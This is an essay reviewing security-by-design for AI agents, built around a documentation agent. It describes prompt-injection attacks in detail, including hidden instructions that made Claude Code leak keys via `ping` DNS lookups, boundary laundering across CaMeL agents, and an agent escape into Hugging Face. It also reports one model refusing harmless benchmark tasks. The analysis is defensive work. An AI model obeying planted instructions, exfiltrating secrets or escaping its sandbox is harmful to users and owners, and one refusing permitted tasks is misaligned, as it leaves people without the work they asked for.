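# Security by Design for AI Systems Without a Complete or Stable System Model

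## What security by design assumes, and where learning systems depart from it

Security by design means building protection into a computer system from the start instead of adding it once the system works. Engineers start from a description of the system's parts, its likely attackers and the behaviour its owners permit, and choose safeguards to fit that description. An early statement of the idea came from the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts that the commercial machines of the day could not keep such users apart. Their designers had planned for accidents but not for hostile users, and later patching was unlikely to fix this.

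Anderson attributed much of the trouble to the lack of a description. Without one, developers could not turn security requirements into technical specifications and had no standard for judging the finished product. They added safeguards case by case and could not tell whether they had missed any part that needed one.

With AI systems, designers again lack a complete description of what they are securing. Nobody can fully specify what a trained network will do, and its tools, data and instructions change while it runs. How much of security by design still applies to such systems is disputed.

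### The argument behind a secure design

A system model describes a system's components, the interfaces between them, the data that crosses those interfaces and the environment around the system. A threat model describes what attackers want, know and can do. It should also list the threats the system does not protect against. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) urge AI researchers to do this because they think researchers say much about what a system guarantees and too little about what it does not.

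A security policy is the set of rules that define which actions and information flows are allowed. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes each rule in terms of a subject (something active, such as a running program), an object (something passive, such as a file) and an operation that the subject may perform on the object. A common default is to refuse whatever the rules do not explicitly allow.

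A reference monitor is a trusted component that enforces a policy by checking every requested action against it before the action happens. No request can be able to bypass the monitor, no attacker can be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse thoroughly. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold, normally the reference monitor, the policy itself, the operating system and the underlying hardware. Designers try to keep it small because a fault anywhere inside it can allow the policy to be violated.

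With these pieces in place, the security argument runs as follows.

1. The system model covers every way in which a component could affect something worth protecting, and it stays true while the system is in use.
2. The threat model covers every attacker who matters.
3. For every behaviour that the system model and the threat model leave possible, the reference monitor blocks whatever the policy forbids.
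4. Therefore no forbidden action takes place.

Engineers can often do step 3 well, and for a small monitor they can sometimes prove that they have. But the conclusion still depends on the two premises above it. Step 1 requires a system model that is both complete, meaning it covers every behaviour relevant to security, and stable, meaning it stays true during use. The conclusion also applies only to the policy as written. NIST warns that if the rules are inaccurate or leave something out, the system has a gap even if the monitor applies them correctly.

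Testing cannot stand in for this argument. Anderson's panel looked at "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system, and noted that when such a team fails, its employer learns only that the system's security is unknown. (No tiger team known to the panel had failed yet.)

For a simple program, the whole argument is very short. One example is a script that counts the open issue reports in a code repository every night and writes the number to one file. The policy allows it to read the list of issues and write that file. The text of the issues hardly matters, since the script only counts them.

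### An agent that reads issue reports

A developer could replace the script with an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that let it act. The model is the trained network itself, here a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The developer asks the agent to read recent issue reports in a repository and update the project's documentation accordingly, and gives it access to files, the command line and the network.

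*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security, opens with this task and shows how it goes wrong. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the file with the developer's cloud credentials, send its contents to an outside address and delete the directory that stores the project's history. This is prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The agent has all the developer's permissions, so the operating system detects nothing unusual, and the log afterwards lists plausible commands.

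The scenario is an illustration, but a similar attack has been described against a real system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other firms, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a command for checking whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping` without asking. Before contacting a computer, `ping` looks up that computer's name on the internet. The attacker had the agent put the stolen data into the name, so the lookup sent the data out.

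A system model for the documentation agent might look like this.

| Part | What the developer can write down | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The AI model's version, the tools, the operating system | What the AI model will produce from a given text |
| Inputs | The request, the repository, the issue tracker | What strangers will write, and which of it will work as an instruction |
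| Interfaces | Files, commands and network, with the operations each offers | Which operations the agent will request, in what order |
| Data flows | Issue text goes in, edits and commands come out | Which input shaped which output, since the AI model mixes them all |
| Authority | The developer's account and its permissions | How much of that authority the task needs |
| Environment | The software installed on the first day | Pages, packages and tool descriptions fetched during the work |

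Some gaps in a system model come from carelessness, such as failing to look up what `ping` does with a name. The gaps in the right-hand column are harder to avoid, because no manual exists for what this AI model will request after reading an issue that nobody has written yet.

As the example stands, nothing separates the AI model from the command line, so the model is part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anybody intended it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, find the same problem in many agents and explain why a trained network is poorly suited to this role. A monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, and attackers can search systematically for requests that get through.

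A designer can handle some gaps in a system model by assuming the worst. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, runs agents for jobs like this one under the name Agentic Workflows, and its *Security Architecture* sets out a system model for them. The trusted parts are the hardware, the core of the operating system, the software that isolates programs from one another, and three privileged components that control the agent's connections. The model assumes that an attacker can take over any untrusted component and make it do anything its privileges allow. It excludes attacks on the hardware or on cryptography, and leaks through side channels such as timing. It does not need to describe the agent's own behaviour, because GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it should not.

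That fills in much of the table, but not the inputs. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, advises that documentation agents read only material from people with an established relationship to the project, while agents that sort incoming reports need to see what the public writes. The documentation agent in the example does a bit of both, because it learns from strangers' reports that a page is wrong. If the developer blocks those reports, the agent can no longer do that part of its job.

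### Four assumptions that agents break

Chen and colleagues argue that systems of this kind violate four assumptions that conventional security engineering depends on. They reviewed 50 papers, 37 of them preprints, but the four assumptions come from their analysis, not from a count across those papers, and some deserve more credence than others.

Complete specification is the assumption that somebody can define acceptable behaviour precisely before the system goes into use. An agent's behaviour, however, is determined only as it runs, by the request, the retrieved text, the results from tools and whatever the agent has stored from earlier sessions. The request is also often vague. "Update the documentation accordingly", for example, leaves unclear whether the agent may run the project's code to check an example, or install a package in order to run it. In a smaller example from Christodorescu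 and colleagues, an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 needs only to reach that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change while untrusted text from the issue is still in the AI model's context. Translating intentions into rules therefore becomes a recurring task rather than one confined to the design stage.

Chen and colleagues also say that agents undo the assumption that tests, reviews and formal analysis can determine whether a system is safe to release. No limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when the inputs and combinations of tools are new each time. This argument is convincing for the agent as a whole, but less so for a small conventional monitor outside the AI model, which engineers can analyse as well as they ever could. The usefulness of verification before release therefore depends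 largely on how much of the agent's security that monitor can provide.

Of the four claims, the one about failure as an exception draws the weakest contrast with the past. According to this claim, conventional security treats a compromise as an event to prevent, whereas an agent's operators must expect partial compromise as a normal condition. But Anderson's panel was already planning for a hostile user inside the machine in 1972, and the NIST handbook, written for systems in general, tells designers to detect insecure states and recover from them. The new difficulty with agents is that hostile text arrives through the same component that does the useful work.

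Stable delegation means that it stays clear who is acting and on whose authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a "principal" as the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore the unit of accountability. In the example, the operating system treats the developer as the only principal, although the person steering the agent may be whoever wrote the issue. The problem gets worse when agents pass work to one another. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a 2026 survey, points out that the user's intention and the limits of the permission then exist only as ordinary language in the text that the agents exchange. Any agent along the way can alter or misread that text, so later agents have no reliable original to check a request against.

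### Incomplete and unstable are different problems

The four assumptions run together two problems that need different remedies.

Incompleteness means that the system model leaves out behaviour relevant to security because nobody can specify it. Even if the developer in the example kept the AI model, the tools and the repository fixed, nobody could list all the issue texts that would lead the AI model to request the credentials file. Christodorescu and colleagues give two reasons. The same text can produce different outputs because generating them involves random sampling. An AI model also does not work with a small set of discrete commands, so attackers can use search and optimization to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

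Instability means that an accurate system model stops being accurate. Suppose the agent reaches the issue tracker through a tool run by another organisation and connected by the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking AI models to tools. The tool comes with a written description of how to use it, which the AI model reads. If the tool's operator rewrites that description, the agent may behave differently even though the developer has changed nothing. Chen and colleagues list poisoned and changeable descriptions among the known ways of inducing unsafe or covert behaviour.

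Fixing component versions addresses instability but not incomplete knowledge of the system. GitHub's system ties each third-party step in a workflow to an exact revision, so the step's author cannot swap the code unnoticed, but this does not help predict how the AI model will respond to a new issue. Conversely, a complete description of the current AI model would lose its value when the vendor replaced the model.

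Freezing also rules out some useful behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to summarise one issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and reads both. The agent has changed its task because of text it read, as happens in prompt injection, but here the user welcomes the change. They compare this to programs that load new code while running. Web browsers do so constantly and restrict each script according to its origin, but an agent usually has no reliable record of where an instruction came from.

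### Engineers never fully understood ordinary software either

People have not always known what their conventional programs did, either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the classic argument for this in a 1984 lecture. He described altering a compiler, the program that turns source code into the machine code a computer runs, so that it added a back door whenever it compiled the login program. A reader of the compiler's source code would notice that, so he made a second alteration, which added both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code. Every later compiler built with the altered one would still contain them, but anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong.

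Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, concludes from this that trust in software depends on layers nobody inspects, and that an attacker can plant behaviour where inspection stops. Supply chains have since multiplied those layers, and security teams now defend products built from open-source packages, cloud services and firmware that they did not write and often cannot examine.

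Both problems from the documentation agent, an unstable system model and an incomplete one, also occur in conventional systems. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) describes the events of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file and 8.5 million Windows computers failed, with estimated damages of over $5 billion. The company's initial analysis, in Shaw's paraphrase, was that it had validated the code in February and had since released only data. The system was unstable because new data could change how the validated code behaved. Shaw's other example is software that measures wafers in a semiconductor plant. An engineer changed some data that his component collected for its own use, and other teams complained because they had come to depend on it without his knowing. His system model had been incomplete since they began relying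 on that data.

Shaw concludes that developers mostly work until a result is good enough for its purpose, and that they should say openly how good it is. Hall and colleagues similarly hold that nobody can write a single specification of what "security" means across all settings. A complete and stable system model was therefore always an ideal, and an objection to security by design for agents that rests only on their falling short of it would also apply to web browsers.

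According to Shaw, AI changes the kind of uncertainty engineers face. Engineers have long dealt with randomness from physical devices and varying inputs, but an AI model's results are themselves statistical predictions, and assurances about them can only be probabilistic.

Dykstra looks instead at how agents affect the people trying to understand a system, and names four shifts: pace, authorship, opacity and delegation. Agents produce patches, tests and summaries in seconds or minutes, faster than reviewers can absorb them. Authorship becomes harder to trace. A change to the documentation may start with a stranger's issue and pass through an AI model, an automated test and a maintainer's approval, after which it is hard to reconstruct who changed what and why. Opacity arises because agents give fluent explanations that may not match the process behind their output, and busy readers may accept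 these in place of evidence. Delegation gives agents real authority over code and infrastructure, so people who don't fully understand the system must decide what the agent may do in the meantime.

The changes in pace and authorship look like faster versions of old trends, since large projects had automated pipelines and many contributors long before agents. The stronger claim is about the four in combination. Security analysis used to assume that the system people examine takes no part in the examination. The documentation agent clearly breaks that assumption, because it writes the pages from which maintainers will later learn how the system works. If a planted issue has distorted those pages, the next system model may inherit the error. Dykstra argues this from worked examples, so how often it happens is still unknown.

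Organisations have always relied on colleagues whose minds nobody can inspect. Dykstra argues that these colleagues differ from AI agents because a person who approves a change can face questions and sanctions, works at a speed that review procedures can match, and tends to say when they are unsure. Outsiders can manipulate people too, but they may be able to steer an agent just by writing an issue.

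People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that established engineering can still secure these systems if designers treat the AI model as untrusted and enforce the policy outside it. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails (checks meant to block forbidden inputs, outputs or actions) withstands every hostile prompt. He concludes that defenders must keep searching for weaknesses, updating their defences and preparing to recover. A more ambitious programme would build the missing system model. It can draw on Hall and colleagues' argument that explicit modelling is essential even for systems too complex to describe in full, provided its limits are also explicit. Dykstra assumes that understanding will always be partial and wants accountability for it through stated limits,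 evidence that others can inspect and someone responsible for what remains unknown.

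## The case for established engineering with the AI model treated as untrusted

Security engineers have long built secure systems from parts they did not trust, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same approach to agents. Its main proposal is that designers should assume nothing about how the AI model behaves. The model may be well trained, or it may contain a hidden back door, pursue goals of its own or obey instructions in an issue report it reads. In every case, a monitor outside the model checks each action before it happens. Only an authorised user, administrator or developer can set the policy that the monitor applies, and nothing the agent reads can make that policy allow more.

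As with GitHub's workflows, the system model can leave out the AI model's behaviour if the designer assumes that the AI model may request anything. It must still fully describe the action boundary, meaning every interface through which the agent can reach something worth protecting, such as files, commands, network connections and stored memories. These interfaces are ordinary software, which engineers know how to examine. The assumption also holds if the vendor replaces the AI model, because the new one can do no more through those interfaces than the designer already allowed for.

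On this view, better training still helps because it leaves the monitor with less to stop, but security cannot depend on training alone. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a developer's reason for limiting access. The company divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, a level of access the company would have refused a year earlier.

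The proposal covers forbidden actions, whether they result from an attack, a mistake or a badly trained AI model, but not harm done through permitted actions. If a planted issue causes the documentation agent to write a false installation instruction on a page it may edit, the monitor has no rule against the edit.

### Borrowed programs

Saltzer and Schroeder reported in 1975, much as Anderson's panel had, that every trial break-in on a general-purpose system had succeeded. Because nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. They said the principles worked best as warnings, not absolute rules.

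Their glossary defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The documentation agent is much like a borrowed program, because the developer did not write the AI model and cannot read it like source code, but wants it to work on the project's files.

Operating systems routinely run programs that their users did not write. To open a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allows or denies it. The kernel can do this without knowing the program's purpose, but it must withstand every request the program could make, including requests designed to break the kernel itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the same requirement for any trusted component that an AI model can reach.

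The operating-system analogy works less well for where the rules come from. The developer of an Android app chooses its permissions once, for a fixed purpose, and the user can see them at installation, whereas an agent's task can change with the user's next sentence. The analogy therefore supports the claim that engineers can enforce a policy on a component they do not understand, but gives no reason to think they will have the right policy. The paper lists translating plain-language wishes into verified rules as an open problem.

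The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had officially taken this view earlier. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring wrote for the agency that AI is a type of software system and that its makers should start by applying existing software security practices. They accept that some problems specific to AI would remain, such as altered inputs that cause an image classifier to mislabel them. They think these problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change the output can also break into the conventional software around the AI model.

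Lai and Spring make a more modest claim. They ask for ordinary care in building AI software, such as spam filters and tools that score credit or read X-rays. They do not propose treating the AI model as a possible attacker inside the system.

### Five principles and the documentation agent

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies on five principles. Two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, are on Saltzer and Schroeder's list under the same names.

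Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The documentation agent needs to read the issues and the repository, and to write to the documentation folder. It does not need the cloud credentials, an open connection to the internet or the power to delete the project's history. If the agent had lacked those permissions, the attacker who planted the issue in the previous section could not have achieved any of their three aims. A short list of permissions can still be too broad. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, discusses a gym agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. The documentation agent's permissions would have the same defect if they let it edit any page on a site that several projects share.

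Tamper resistance means that an attacker cannot take over the trusted computing base. Suppose a settings file in the repository lists the commands the agent may run without asking. An agent that can write to the repository can then change that list, so the developer has to keep the file somewhere else. The agent's notes from earlier sessions need similar protection if the agent later treats them as the developer's preferences.

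Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request, whatever route it takes. This is hard on the command line because a single permission to run commands opens many routes, and Claude Code's designers overlooked one of them, `ping`. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned designers to be sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since authority may have changed. If a developer's single approval lets the agent run a command indefinitely, the agent can still run it after the task that justified the approval has ended.

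Secure information flow concerns what happens to data after a component has legitimately read it. The documentation agent might read a private configuration file to explain a setting, and it has to write public pages. Both actions are acceptable, but copying a password from the file to a page is not. Information-flow control deals with this by labelling data and restricting where labelled data may go.

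However, an AI model mixes everything it reads, so for now the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder described a system called ADEPT that treated classified files similarly, marking all of a program's output with the highest classification encountered during the run. If the developer applied that rule to the documentation agent, everything it wrote after opening one private file would count as private, so it could not publish any of it. Researchers call this label explosion. A maintainer could read the finished page and release it as a controlled exception, but deciding safely who may authorise such exceptions is itself an old problem.

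The fifth principle is to allow for human error, which the paper calls the "human weak link". Users approve requests they have not understood, administrators write rules that are too loose, and programmers introduce bugs into the monitor. This is a reason to ask the developer when there is something a person can judge, such as the finished change to a page, rather than at every command. However, it is hard to tell when a design allows enough for error, and the principle includes no test for this.

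### Eleven attacks in hindsight

As evidence, the researchers analysed eleven attacks on AI products and tools, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, and identified the principles each system had violated. In an earlier paper by much of the same team, Christodorescu and colleagues analysed the same eleven attacks and proposed a defence for each.

Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a member of the team, and one comes from the security company Zenity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the attacks "representative" but gives no rule for choosing them. Christodorescu and colleagues also said they chose them to illustrate the variety of vulnerabilities that occur in practice, which seems a better description than "representative". One researcher's discoveries can show that certain kinds of failure exist, but not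 how common each kind is or what share of all attacks the principles would stop. The paper's expectation that its mechanisms would eliminate "a large fraction of attacks" is therefore a forecast.

| Principle violated | Attacks marked in the paper's summary table | Attacks if one adds those named only in its text |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
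| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 2 |

The two columns of figures differ because the paper's table and text are inconsistent about two attacks, one on ChatGPT's memory feature and one on Cursor. The Cursor attack worked only if a developer had switched off approval requests, but the table does not list it as human error. Matching failures to principles takes judgement, so another team might have produced somewhat different totals.

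Secure information flow would have prevented all eleven attacks, which is the most striking result but probably the least informative. In these attacks hostile material influenced what a system did, often so that private data reached an outsider, and calling that an unauthorised flow of information is close to repeating that an attack took place. It is also the principle that nobody yet knows how to apply precisely to an AI model, so the result does not show a developer what to build.

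The other principles lead to more definite advice, some of it readier for use than the rest. Some proposed defences are plain engineering, such as preventing an agent from changing its own security settings. Others depend on the task. A fixed list of folders is easy to enforce, for example, but the right list may differ from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that judging whether a web page is trustworthy, or cleaning ordinary text before storing it, often takes a classifier. The trusted part of the system then depends on statistical judgements again, and they suspect that provable defences may be impossible on that basis.

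An analysis of successful attacks also has no comparison group. It includes no agents that followed all five principles and were breached anyway, and none that ignored the principles and came to no harm. The eleven cases do show that security engineers already had names for these failures, and that for each one there was something to change outside the AI model. This supports the approach but doesn't show that it works.

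### Can the system hold a capable agent?

All of this assumes that the monitor remains secure. An AI model that is good at finding flaws in software may find one in the software that confines it. According to *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), an off-the-shelf virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) cannot contain an agent skilled at hacking because it has too many features that the agent could exploit. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

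*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* first appeared in May 2026, and a later revision responds to the incident. The revision argues that the incident does not show confinement to be inherently ineffective, because the protections fell short on complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege. This reply deserves some suspicion, because if every escape is attributed to incomplete application of the principles, no escape could count as evidence against them.

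*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from a point similar to one Anderson's panel made about tiger teams: people can see a system fail, but can never see that it is secure. One system that takes a protective measure and fails refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient for security. The claim that the measure is necessary cannot be refuted, because that would take a secure system that did without it, and nobody can ever establish that a system is secure.

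The case for treating the AI model as untrusted includes a claim that, by Herley's argument, cannot be refuted. The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. However long a model resists attack, it might still fail tomorrow. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not refute the prediction that somebody will guess it. The conjecture may well be true, and the many past failures of such defences support it.

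The claim that the principles are sufficient can be refuted if people can tell whether a system follows them before anyone attacks it. They largely can. Before the documentation agent reads its first issue, an engineer can check whether it can open a network connection that bypasses the monitor, write to the policy file or read the credentials. If it can do none of these and still sends out the credentials, something is wrong with the claim and not just with the developer's diligence.

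Other conditions are less precise. Whether the agent needed a permission depends on how one interprets the task. The paper's version of secure information flow also covers side channels, and nobody has a complete list of those.

The history of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, shows that a condition can fail even after careful checking. Böhme (2024) recounts in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that researchers wrote a 200,000-line proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of code kept information confidential under a given policy. Four years later, Spectre appeared. This attack exploits the way processors guess ahead at a program's next steps, and it lets an attacker infer secrets from small differences in timing. Böhme writes that seL4 has since needed a further property, that its timing must not depend on secrets.

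Böhme thinks each counterexample to a security claim should lead engineers to improve both the system and the method that failed to protect it. By that standard, it is reasonable to blame a failure on incompletely applied principles only if doing so produces a specific check for the next system to pass, and not just the name of a principle.

The reply also relies on a guarantee that is true almost by definition. The guarantee holds only if the policy is right, the monitor sees every request and the trusted computing base works correctly, so an agent that escapes through a bug in that base does not disprove it. The practical objection about capable agents is that real teams may be unable to meet these conditions against an opponent that is very good at finding bugs. The Hugging Face incident does count as evidence for that objection, since a leading AI company failed to meet the conditions.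 The researchers concede that building and validating such confinement is difficult, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

Their best answer to this is to keep the trusted computing base small, which Saltzer and Schroeder called economy of mechanism and put first on their list of design principles. They explained that flaws in a protection mechanism do not show up in normal use, so people have to find them by inspecting the software line by line. That is much easier with a kernel of 8,700 lines than with a general-purpose virtual machine that also runs a display.

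Practitioners have not followed this advice very well. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of information security, whereas simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive". Confining a capable agent depends heavily on the latter two. Treating the model as untrusted may therefore be sound but still require a discipline that the industry has rarely shown, even with conventional programs.

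### What an explicit policy offers

The researchers claim that an explicit policy has three advantages over relying on the AI model's own behaviour. One is that people can interpret the policy's decisions. When the monitor refuses to let the documentation agent download a package, the developer can find the rule responsible and decide whether it makes sense.

Engineers can also analyse an explicit policy before anyone attacks the system. They can check whether any permitted action would let the agent write outside the documentation folder, and whether the monitor meets its specification. Testing the AI model, by contrast, covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Analysing the policy does not, however, show whether it captures what the user wanted.

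Engineers can also strengthen a policy monotonically, meaning that a new restriction never undoes an old one. Each restriction only removes actions from the permitted set, so every action that was already excluded stays excluded. Retraining an AI model to resist one attack gives no such assurance about other attacks, because it may change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

The researchers say this holds only if the rules keep their meaning and the enforcement stays correct and unchanged. For example, if the policy lets the documentation agent run the project's tests and somebody changes what the tests do, the agent can do new things even though nobody has edited the policy.

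Monotonic strengthening also has a drawback, which follows from Herley's argument. Each new attack is a reason to add a restriction, but no observation can show that a restriction was unnecessary, so restrictions tend to accumulate. The developer might cut off the agent's network access after one incident, its command line after another, and its access to issues written by strangers after a third. Each step preserves every earlier protection, but by the end the agent can no longer read the reports that identify which pages are wrong.

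## How enforcement around an AI model works and what can be proved about it

Blocking every report from strangers protects the documentation agent from prompt injection but leaves it with little to do. Plan-then-execute designs try to avoid this tradeoff by having the agent commit to a plan before it reads any reports, so that nothing in a report can add a step. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents one such design, CaMeL, which much recent work builds on.

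### A plan made before the reading starts

As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL splits the work between two AI models and an interpreter. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing the tools return. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The other model, which is quarantined, reads the untrusted text, has no tools, and can only return a value to the program. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, it runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, the arguments and those records.

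For the documentation agent, the program might do the following:

1. Fetch the issues opened in the past week.
2. Ask the quarantined AI model, for each issue, whether it reports an error in the documentation, on which page, and what the text should say instead.
3. If the page is in the documentation folder, write the correction into a draft of that page.
4. Show the developer the drafts.

The planted issue still reaches the quarantined AI model, which may follow its instructions completely. This achieves little, because the program has no step that opens the credentials file, contacts an outside address or deletes the project's history. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information. A stranger who writes an issue can still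 influence whether step 3 runs, because the program already contains that branch, but cannot add a new branch.

A stranger can also supply a false correction in step 2. A fixed plan doesn't prevent this, because the plan calls for writing to the page. The policy has to handle it, using the interpreter's record that the correction came from an issue. It can allow the correction in a draft and refuse it on a published page.

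CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If the developer wants a maintainer to approve every page before publication and the planner leaves that step out, CaMeL would work through all the issues and fail at the end. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. Their system translates the program into a finite set of states and searches every path through them for violations of ordering rules, such as "no publication before approval". If it finds one, the planner receives that path and can repair the program. The system assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

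### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that all used CaMeL. The user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent fetched the data from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email it to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never saw that instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a message to a third agent that handled notifications. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

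The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one tool returns untrusted text. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the receiving planner reads only the instructions. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

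The evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, along with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. The evaluation divided each setting's tools among several agents and ran 949 combinations of task and attack for each AI model and each level of protection. It set no policies on data, so the results show what fixed plans achieve alone.

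| AI model | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% |

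Every attack that got past plain CaMeL used boundary laundering. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, and this lowered its completion rates. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% when unprotected and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without help, so adding CaMeL only reduced the number of tasks it completed. This result is not a good reason to leave CaMeL out, because the attacks did not adapt to their target. The researchers note that in large-scale tests, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading AI model examined. For a strong AI model, CaMeL's benefit is protection against attacks that no benchmark includes, so a benchmark score cannot measure it.

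The researchers also found that the loss in completed tasks tends to shrink as AI models improve, though the evidence is mixed. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, plain CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by only 5 percentage points, but it lowered Fable 5's by about 21, more than the 17-point drop for the older GPT-4.1. The margins of error are wide, and the trend is clearer for multi-CaMeL. Enforcement has other drawbacks too. *Flowsh* (2026) and other systems discussed below use extra machinery for every command, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust prompts.

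Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner fixed the program too early, before seeing the tools' results. Sometimes a result showed that another step was needed, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, which the program used as if it were correct.

### How labels spread

Information-flow control does not need a complete plan, so the AI model can still choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Labels on the data determine which actions the monitor allows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

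A label can record who might have written a piece of data and who may read it. In the running example, a stranger wrote the issue and everyone may read it. The developer wrote a private configuration file that only the developer and a maintainer may read. When the AI model reads both and produces a paragraph, the system combines the labels:

- possible writers of the result = writers of the issue ∪ writers of the file = {stranger, developer}
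- permitted readers of the result = readers of the issue ∩ readers of the file = {developer, maintainer}

Anyone who influenced either source may have influenced the result, so the result's set of possible influencers is the union of the sources' sets. The result may also reveal either source, so a reader needs permission for both, and the set of permitted readers is the intersection.

The monitor can then apply two rules. It allows an action with real consequences, such as changing a page, only if everything that led to the action is trusted. It allows the agent to send data to a destination only if everyone who can see that destination is allowed to read the data. The second rule limits the damage from a successful injection even where the monitor does not enforce the first.

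Label explosion happens because an AI model's output carries the combined label of everything in its context. Every tool result adds to the context, so the label can become more restrictive but never less. Once the documentation agent has read one issue from a stranger, the monitor must treat all the agent's later actions as possibly influenced by that stranger, including the edits the developer asked for.

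Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks under way.

| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

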